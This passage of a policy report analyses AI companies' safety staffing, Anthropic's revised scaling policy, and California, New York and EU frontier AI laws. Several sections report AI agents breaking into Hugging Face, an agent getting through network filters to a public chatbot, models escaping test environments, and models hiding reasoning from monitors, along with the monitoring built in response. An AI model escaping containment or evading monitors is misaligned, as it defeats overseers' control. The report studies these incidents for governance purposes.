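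Constantin makes a different objection, that after OpenAI's change no single team had all the information. Suppose one group finds that a model has become slightly better at breaking into computers, and another finds that it has become slightly better at hiding what it is doing. Each result might be acceptable on its own, even though the two together justify delaying the model's release. A committee such as the Safety Advisory Group could recognise this if it receives all the results and has time to study them. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

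The best place for safety staff within a company probably depends on their job. Those who develop training methods have the most to gain from working inside research teams, while those who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release need some independence from whoever wants to release it. European legislators similarly required large platforms to keep their compliance function separate from operational departments. At OpenAI, the July memo put both kinds of staff under an executive who is also responsible for research. This makes their independence depend heavily on one person, though it doesn't prove that anyone overruled them.

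Embedding also makes staffing harder to measure. If 20 researchers each spend half their time on safety, the company could truthfully report 20, 10 or no safety staff.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The available figures for Anthropic cover only total staff. Pasricha reported growth from 85 to 300 during 2023. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, gives about 950 by November 2024 and 1,097 in 2025. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a less reliable source, gives roughly 5,000 in June 2026. These totals are not very consistent. Contrary Research calls 1,097 a 471% increase since 2022, which implies about 190 people that year, more than twice Pasricha's figure for the start of 2023.

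These growth figures cannot replace a count of safety staff. Anthropic grew from 950 to 5,000 employees, so a safety team there would have had to grow more than fivefold to keep the same share of staff.

Anthropic's most prominent recent departure is also weak evidence about its safety teams. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that more than 100 million people saw. He had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He resigned in protest over safety, but his exit did not change the size of the safety teams.

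Google DeepMind safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. They gave no headcount, but these rates mean the team nearly doubled in about twenty months. OpenAI's equivalent group was losing almost half its members during part of that time. Both companies faced the same outlook for American rules, so something else, such as trust in management, must explain the difference.

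Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI only weeks earlier, so expected deregulation probably doesn't explain the timing. The effect on safety work depends on what the team's members did next.

xAI would be an especially useful case because it sued to block Colorado's AI law, which suggests that its managers had thought about looser rules and wanted them. Testing for an effect would take counts of its safety staff from before and after the lawsuit. The company's total headcount couldn't replace them.

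### OpenAI's changes and the policy calendar

If expected deregulation caused the changes at OpenAI, they should cluster in periods when rules were becoming less likely. The table includes SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Outlook for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment's leaders resign and the team closes | Tightening: the Biden order is in force and SB 1047 is advancing |
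| By August 2024 | About 14 of 30 long-term safety staff have left | Tightening: the EU AI Act enters into force and SB 1047 nears its final vote |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closes | Unclear: SB 1047 is dead and a presidential election is days away |
| Spring 2025 | Preparedness loses its second head | Loosening: President Trump has revoked the Biden order |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment's closure becomes public | Mixed: SB 53 is in force, but the White House is attacking state AI laws |
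| July 2026 | The head of safety systems leaves and OpenAI reorganises Preparedness | Mixed: New York has passed the RAISE Act, while the EU delays part of the AI Act |
| October 2026 | OpenAI confirms three dismissals and another safety leader resigns | Tightening: senators are pressing for a federal safety law |

The largest known loss of people came while rules were becoming more likely. Those who left in the spring of 2024 could not have been reacting to American deregulation, which began the following January, and few could have been confident of the election result. Salib described the threat of regulation as "looming" at the time, and suggested that it might be discouraging safety work at OpenAI. A company that expects to be held accountable for a danger has reason to talk about it less, and perhaps to value the people who investigate it less. This explanation is speculative, but it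 fits the dates better than expected deregulation does.

Expected deregulation is harder to rule out as a cause of the AGI Readiness team's closure. The veto of SB 1047 a few weeks earlier had blocked the most demanding American bill, and a company that had kept advisers partly to influence such laws might then have wanted fewer of them. But the closure coincided with Brundage's resignation, and he gave other reasons for leaving.

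Spring 2025 best fits the hypothesis that expected deregulation weakens safety work. Biden's executive order on AI had been revoked, and developers were mainly bound by voluntary promises. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and notes that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, contrary to its promises. These are changes in safety work itself, which matter more than changes in job titles. They are also what we would expect if companies do safety work to avert legislation and the threat of legislation fades. However, Obsolete attributes the changes to competition, and both companies were releasing models in quick succession at the time. OpenAI disputed the account of reduced testing and said its practices were still rigorous.

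The events of 2026 are weak evidence on whether expected deregulation shrinks safety teams, because some rules were tightening while others were loosening. SB 53 was in force throughout, and it should protect the work of OpenAI's Preparedness team but not the team itself. OpenAI's description of the new arrangement is consistent with that.

Coxon's resignation shows that departures can also change expectations of regulation. The News International reported that the resignation led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the heads of leading AI companies calling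 for a slowdown in the same days. A researcher who later compares resignations with the chance of regulation would see both rise that month, and could wrongly conclude that stricter rules drive safety-minded people away.

### The reasons people gave for leaving

Several of those who left explained themselves in public, and none of the explanations below names expected deregulation.

| Person | Left | Main reason given | What they said about rules |
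|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost trust that its leaders would handle AGI responsibly | Later criticised OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Disagreed about priorities and lacked computing power | Nothing in his reported statement |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish, among others | Wanted cooperation with China on safety |
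| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies were racing each other and "gambling with our lives" | Gave the race as his reason, not the law |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | A culture of hurrying from launch to launch | Said the problem went deeper than new laws |

Sutskever's farewell contained no complaint. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

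Kokotajlo came closest to connecting safety staff with regulation. He told Goldman that the plan in 2022 had been to evaluate the risks of AGI, get voluntary commitments from companies, and use both as a template for legislation. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risks. On this account, some safety staff were there to help bring about a law, whereas in the economic models voluntary safety work helps to prevent one. These staff would lose part of their purpose once the company decided to fight the law, even if the law was likely to pass.

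Robinson addressed the question of rules most directly. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) paraphrases him as blaming the culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. But nuclear plants are rigorous partly because inspectors can shut them down, and a company that expected inspectors with that power might stop rushing its launches.

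The other explanations have the same problem. Leike knew that his team was short of computing power, but he may not have known whether executives would have given it more if they had expected a strict law. The company's expectations about regulation would influence budget meetings that departing employees didn't attend, so their silence about deregulation is only moderate evidence that it didn't contribute. The silence of Kokotajlo and Brundage is stronger evidence, because they worked in governance and policy and would probably have noticed.

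Public letters are also a biased sample. Most people who change jobs don't write one, and those who do tend to be the unhappiest or the best known. Commenters quoted by 爱范儿 mocked employees for discovering their consciences after selling enough shares to stop working. A share sale could make it easier for several people to quit in the same year, whatever was happening in Congress.

### Counts that would settle the question

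No AI company appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. American securities rules require such filings to describe the company's workforce, but not to give a separate figure for safety researchers. Even if one filing included that figure, testing for an effect of expected deregulation would require counts over time.

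Useful data on safety staffing would be quarterly, because annual figures can't separate the effects of the December 2025 order against state AI laws from those of SB 53, which took effect three weeks later. The data would count alignment researchers, people who evaluate dangerous capabilities and people who build safeguards separately, using consistent definitions and converting part-time safety work into full-time equivalents. For each group, it would show how many people joined, resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work, alongside the company's total staff. It would also include the share of computing power used for safety experiments, since the Superalignment team ran short of computing power before its leaders left.

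The dates of budget decisions would also help. If a company approved a smaller safety team in October 2024, an order signed in January 2025 can't have been the reason, even if the staff left in March. Expected deregulation would be hard to dismiss as a cause if such records from several companies showed that the share of staff working on safety fell in the months after the December 2025 order at companies that had been growing steadily, and that the falls were largest among staff whose work no law required.

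Companies could release most of this information without revealing technical secrets, though rivals might use detailed figures to decide whom to recruit. A regulator could also demand it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner demanded similar information from X Corp., and the resulting breakdown is better than anything available for an AI company.

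## Reasons AI companies give for changing their safety commitments

AI companies publish little about the size of their safety teams, but they usually explain changes to their safety policies. These explanations are the most direct evidence available of their motives. Companies write them with customers, investors and legislators in mind, so a stated reason is more credible when it is awkward to admit or when the company later acts on it to its own disadvantage.

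Among AI companies, Anthropic refers to regulation most explicitly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in 2023, was the first frontier safety framework from any company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons.

### Anthropic's pause commitment before and after

Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the old wording, "a public commitment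 not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

The commitment always had an exception. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any case in which a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used this exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

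Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pause commitment. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could greatly speed up AI research, but the company can't yet protect the model's weights from a foreign intelligence service. Under version 2.0, it would have had to pause or invoke the exception. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead if it publishes a report on the risks. Anthropic now recommends protection against state-backed theft for the whole industry, but no longer promises to provide it alone.

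Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place. It had activated those against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and it still promises to keep them whatever its rivals do. Anthropic made three updates between April and May 2026, according to its revision log, and none restored the pause commitment. In the April update, the company said it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy.

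### The three stated reasons

Anthropic (2026) said it changed its commitments because of a combination of ambiguous evidence, politics and safeguards that one company can hardly build alone. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. On safeguards, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

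Anthropic's reasons were partly political. Under its original plan, it had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would help impose safeguards that one company couldn't achieve alone. It wrote that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million if the law makes every rival adopt it too, and $40 million if the company acts alone and loses customers. The expected cost is $19 million if the chance of a law is 70%, and $31 million if the chance is 30%. A company that values the safeguard at $25 million would therefore promise it when the chance is 70% and withdraw the promise if the chance fell to 30%.

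This counts as expected deregulation, but the mechanism differs from that in the economic models of voluntary restraint, because Anthropic says it wanted the law. If its account is right, a lower chance of regulation can lead even companies that favour it to weaken their promises.

Some evidence supports that account. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes remarks by two Anthropic employees. Sam Bowman wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination, and Drake Thomas said staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since as early as January 2025. President Trump took office that month, so expectations about the new government could have contributed from the start, but the December 2025 order against state AI laws can't have started those discussions.

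Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave politics a smaller role. He was disappointed by the lack of regulation but considered it nothing new, and said the revision was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That reason deserves more trust than the political climate because it is less flattering, since it amounts to admitting that a safety promise had become commercially inconvenient.

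Anthropic also has some influence over the political climate. One critic Mowshowitz quotes argued that political will depends partly on what AI developers tell the public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly disparaged the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund write, more mildly, that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than it has.

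The political climate therefore probably helped make the change possible but did not trigger it. The reasons also depend on each other, because a law binding every developer would have weakened the argument about competition.

### New reports and goals, but no staffing promise

Version 3.0 changed Anthropic's commitments without changing its headcount. The announcement doesn't mention the size of the company's safety teams, and much of the new policy creates work for them.

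One addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. One goal is a largely automated way of finding flaws that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. The company had met two of the first goals by 2 April, launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention policies.

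Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must cover models that only its own staff use, if those pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Outside experts must review a report when the model is extremely capable and the published report is heavily redacted, conditions that Williams and Freund consider very narrow. An update in late April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

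Writing these reports and running these projects takes staff, so the policy that dropped the pause commitment may have increased demand for safety staff. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals. Because it made no such promise, Anthropic could shrink the teams responsible and still comply with the policy, as long as it admitted to any goals it missed.

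### Whether the old policy was a promise

Karnofsky argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments well, and that a bad commitment can force a company to work on the wrong safeguards. He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring a model dangerous could trigger a pause, which gave the company a strong incentive to conclude that the model wasn't dangerous. In his view, it is easier to write an honest report when its findings have no automatic consequences.

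Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, and doesn't think it should pause merely because it once promised to. He objects because people had relied on the promise. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and other employees had privately described the policy as binding. Fear of public anger held the company to its word, so he thinks dropping the promise also removed the enforcement. He now treats the company's new commitments as statements of intent.

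Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted in the same post, accused Anthropic of using its commitments to argue for a voluntary approach when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If so, the old policy worked like the voluntary pollution cuts in Maxwell and colleagues' model, and lost much of its purpose once strict rules became unlikely. Thomas replied that the intention was to show that such commitments worked, so that legislators would adopt them. He conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were, which showed "pretty poor judgement".

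Both accounts could be partly true, since a policy can serve as a model for one law and an argument against a stricter one. Under either account, a company would invest less in its promises when it expects no law.

Williams and Freund were mostly negative about version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

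Mowshowitz said he will publicly admit his scepticism was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. In November 2026, the company said it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security work, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic didn't need its old commitment to do that, but outsiders can't tell whether the delay meets Mowshowitz's condition without knowing how long it lasted.

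### Promises that depend on competitors

Other leading companies have also made their safeguards conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI added such a condition to its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) attributes the change to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has contained a similar condition since February 2025.

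| Policy | If this happens | The company may |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | A rival is about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Decide not to adopt its own |
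| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, while keeping its safeguards at "a level more protective" |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Rivals don't adopt stronger safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead | Keep its present safeguards and add no stronger ones |

In every row, the company cites competition or a rival's recklessness, not expected regulation. Yet a law that required the same safeguards of every company would prevent most of these conditions from arising. Federal preemption without a strong federal standard would make them more likely. A company could then relax its safeguards and truthfully cite a competitor, without mentioning the change in the law that had allowed the competitor to operate without them.

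The clauses can also trigger one another, because if one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, several others are then allowed to weaken theirs. Version 3.0 contains one promise that works in the opposite direction, which is to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, summarises OpenAI's plan for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Anthropic made a similar argument for version 3.0, but OpenAI uses it to call for shared limits. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

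### OpenAI's pauses and new safety process

OpenAI tightened its own practices considerably in the second half of 2026, without any new federal rule. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, it attributed the change to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework.

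*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing about two weeks of training, putting its largest training run on hold and starting to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also now requires a new kind of monitoring when it trains its most capable models. Software checks the model's internal activity as the model produces each word or part of a word, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of anything worrying. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a training run needs.

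In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but the team's leader said it did not get enough. In 2026, within weeks of a break-in, OpenAI committed a large amount of computing power to monitoring particular runs. The two commitments are not directly comparable, because the first was for research.

A second incident followed on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet, as quoted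 in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October.

On 28 September, during the pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train a frontier model with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is less than a promise to produce them.

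In November, OpenAI set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), with a review before a model moves between stages. Frontier models now train without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

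### Incidents, rules and other causes

OpenAI's remedies closely match its failures. It hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities, and it then made monitoring compulsory. After an agent got through a network filter, the company took training offline. A general fear of legislation wouldn't explain such specific choices, so the incidents OpenAI cites were probably the main cause.

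OpenAI was under other pressures besides the rogue agents when it slowed AI development. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate in August. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) adds employee resignations and a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees computing power for customers, so the company gives up less than it appears to. Incidents also make regulation more likely, so a company may spend on safety after one partly to prevent new laws. The offshore drillers that hired compliance staff after the Deepwater Horizon spill also faced both an accident and the prospect of new laws.

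In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of misconfigured test environments and reached real computer systems. Beijing Business Today reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training. That would be about 3% of a workforce of roughly 5,000. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", and some of the moves may be temporary, so this isn't a count of new alignment researchers. But the report suggests that Anthropic put more people on safety-related work in the same year that it weakened its safety promises.

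The laws in force had a smaller visible effect. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework goes further than the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Keeping legal compliance in a separate document makes the voluntary policy easier to change.

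In 2026, incidents appear to have prompted investment faster than rules did, at least in containment and monitoring. But those rules mostly require documents. No American AI company has yet faced an inspector who can stop a training run, and a rule giving inspectors that power might have led OpenAI to monitor the model before it escaped.

After an incident, companies also tend to spend money on whatever failed last. A break-in leads to better network filters but gives managers little reason to pay for tests for biological weapons risks, where nothing has visibly gone wrong. During the August pause, OpenAI was disputing a report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, whose work includes those tests.

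Many employees don't think the new measures are enough. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many staff no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some appeared to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that its new requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The sources, who are anonymous, complained about executives' priorities and did not mention looser rules.

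## Ways to make safety staffing and commitments last

Companies that keep safety staff because they fear a new law or another escaped model have less reason to keep them once the fear passes. Commitments last longer when withdrawing them is expensive or legally difficult. European law protects certain compliance officers from dismissal, American states hold AI developers to their own published policies, and regulators use settlements to require companies to have privacy and security posts. OpenAI and Anthropic also answer partly to bodies that ordinary shareholders don't control.

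How well each measure works depends on who can enforce it, what a company loses by withdrawing, whether it stays in force under a new government or owner, and whether it protects safety work or only the paperwork about that work.

### What a penalty for withdrawing changes

In the simplest keep-or-cut example, a company keeps a $10 million team only if the probability p of a rule that would cost it $60 million is above one in six. Suppose closing the team also costs the company W million dollars in fines, lost lawsuits or money it can't recover. The company then keeps the team if 60p + W is more than 10, so each $1 million of W lowers the threshold for p by about 1.7 percentage points.

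| What the company expects to lose by closing the team | Chance of the rule above which it keeps the team |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% |
| A certain penalty of $1 million | 15% |
| A 5% chance of a $150 million penalty | 4.2% |
| A certain loss of $10 million | 0%, so it keeps the team whatever it expects |

A small chance of a large fine can protect a team better than a certain but small fine. California's AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for misusing personal data. But a company acts on its own estimate of the chance of being fined, which will fall if the enforcing agency loses staff or interest. An owner who is running out of cash may also care little about a fine two years away.

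A withdrawal penalty can also discourage hiring. In the example with recruiting costs, a company kept an existing team if p was above 0.25 and built a new one if p was above 0.625. If W is 4, the first threshold falls to 0.15. But a company that sees a 50% chance of wanting to close the team later will add an expected penalty of 2 to the cost of building it, which raises the second threshold to 0.675. Similarly, a company that expects to pay for breaking promises may make fewer of them.

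### Officers whom European law protects from dismissal

The GDPR bars organisations from dismissing or penalising a data protection officer for doing the job, and requires them to provide the resources the job needs. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company must appoint an officer, German law lets it dismiss that officer only for a serious reason.

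The engineering company Leistritz tested the German rule in July 2018, when it dismissed its head of legal affairs, who had also been its data protection officer since February. The company said it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. German courts held that a reorganisation wasn't a serious enough reason for the dismissal. The officer won the case after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that a country may give officers this extra protection, provided that companies can still remove someone who is unqualified or doesn't do the work.

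The protection is weaker in countries without Germany's extra rule. In October 2022 France's highest administrative court found that the GDPR didn't protect a data protection officer whose employer had cited failings in the job. An employer outside Germany may therefore be able to dismiss an officer to cut costs, as long as the officer's advice wasn't the real reason.

The German rule is unusually durable because the officer can enforce it by suing, without a regulator's help, and has a strong motive to do so when their salary is at stake. A new owner inherits the duty, and a new government would have to change the law to remove it. But the rule protects only the officer, so a company with ten privacy staff could dismiss the other nine. The officer would then have to persuade a regulator that one person wasn't enough.

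The DSA's safeguard for the head of compliance is weaker, since the company's own management body can approve the removal. The approval requirement should stop a product executive from removing someone who delays a launch, but it offers little protection where one owner controls the board, as at X. No court appears to have ruled on a removal under this provision.

AI companies have no post with comparable legal protection. Anthropic's policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly outside check of its main procedures, according to Williams and Freund. All three are voluntary. New York's RAISE Act requires each large developer to name three people officials can contact, but doesn't restrict companies from firing them.

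### Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and the EU now legally require frontier safety frameworks, which used to be voluntary. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. The table's American entries come from the statutes, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

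| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write, publish and follow a framework | The same, described "in detail" | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code do so through a framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
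| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who manage critical risks | None in the final act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Effect of US federal preemption | The law gives way | The law gives way | None |

SB 53 protects whatever work a company describes in its framework. If the company promises to test for biological weapons risks before every release, skipping the test would break the law, so someone has to run it. If the company promises only "appropriate evaluation", a much smaller team could be enough. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including "internal governance practices", but sets no minimum for staff, money or computing power.

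SB 53 also lets a developer make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a promise as important as Anthropic's pause commitment without penalty. The rule mainly prevents a company from abandoning a promise quietly, or from keeping it on the website while ignoring it.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In the keep-or-cut example, a guaranteed $10 million penalty would have been enough to save the team, however unlikely a new rule was. A developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of €600 million in Europe, where the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

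The European code also comes closest to protecting resources directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2025, agree that their management will oversee the allocation of enough staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risks. "Enough" is as vague here as in the DSA, but the Commission can ask how a company decided what was enough. Meta refused to sign, and a signatory may leave the code, though the Act's duties would still apply to it.

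New York's law could help enforcement outlast a change in the state's budget. Large developers must cover the costs of the office that supervises them, each paying a proportional share, and they can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the next governor could still appoint a superintendent who isn't interested in enforcing the law.

#### Whistleblowers

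SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

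California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics said late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. New York's legislators left whistleblower protection and third-party audits out of the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

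California's provisions protect reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act on them, but not reports to outside evaluators. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company's reason concerned how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Even if his account is right, the provisions would probably not protect those conversations. They also don't stop a company from closing a whole team for financial reasons, as long as it isn't punishing someone for a report.

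#### The Hugging Face case

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply. This is because the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

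California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and misled the public about it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

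The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in ways that lead to far larger totals. The state has also asked a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, which could matter more than the penalties. In its complaint, the state also blames a culture of putting growth before safety and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

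#### Federal preemption

General laws like these may outlast the AI statutes. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. A bipartisan draft House bill of June 2026 would have suspended state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act but probably not a law against unfair business practices, which applies to every company in the state.

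Preemption need not reduce demand for safety staff if Congress replaces the state laws with stricter federal rules. The same House draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Companies would probably employ more evaluators if they had to persuade an official before each release than if they only had to publish a document.

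Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and officials check their claims. They think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better reporting of serious incidents. On this view, even a short-lived law could be useful, because later lawmakers could still use the reports it produced.

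### Facebook's and Twitter's orders from the Federal Trade Commission

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts duties that a regulator can enforce for years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, has used such orders to make technology companies create staff positions.

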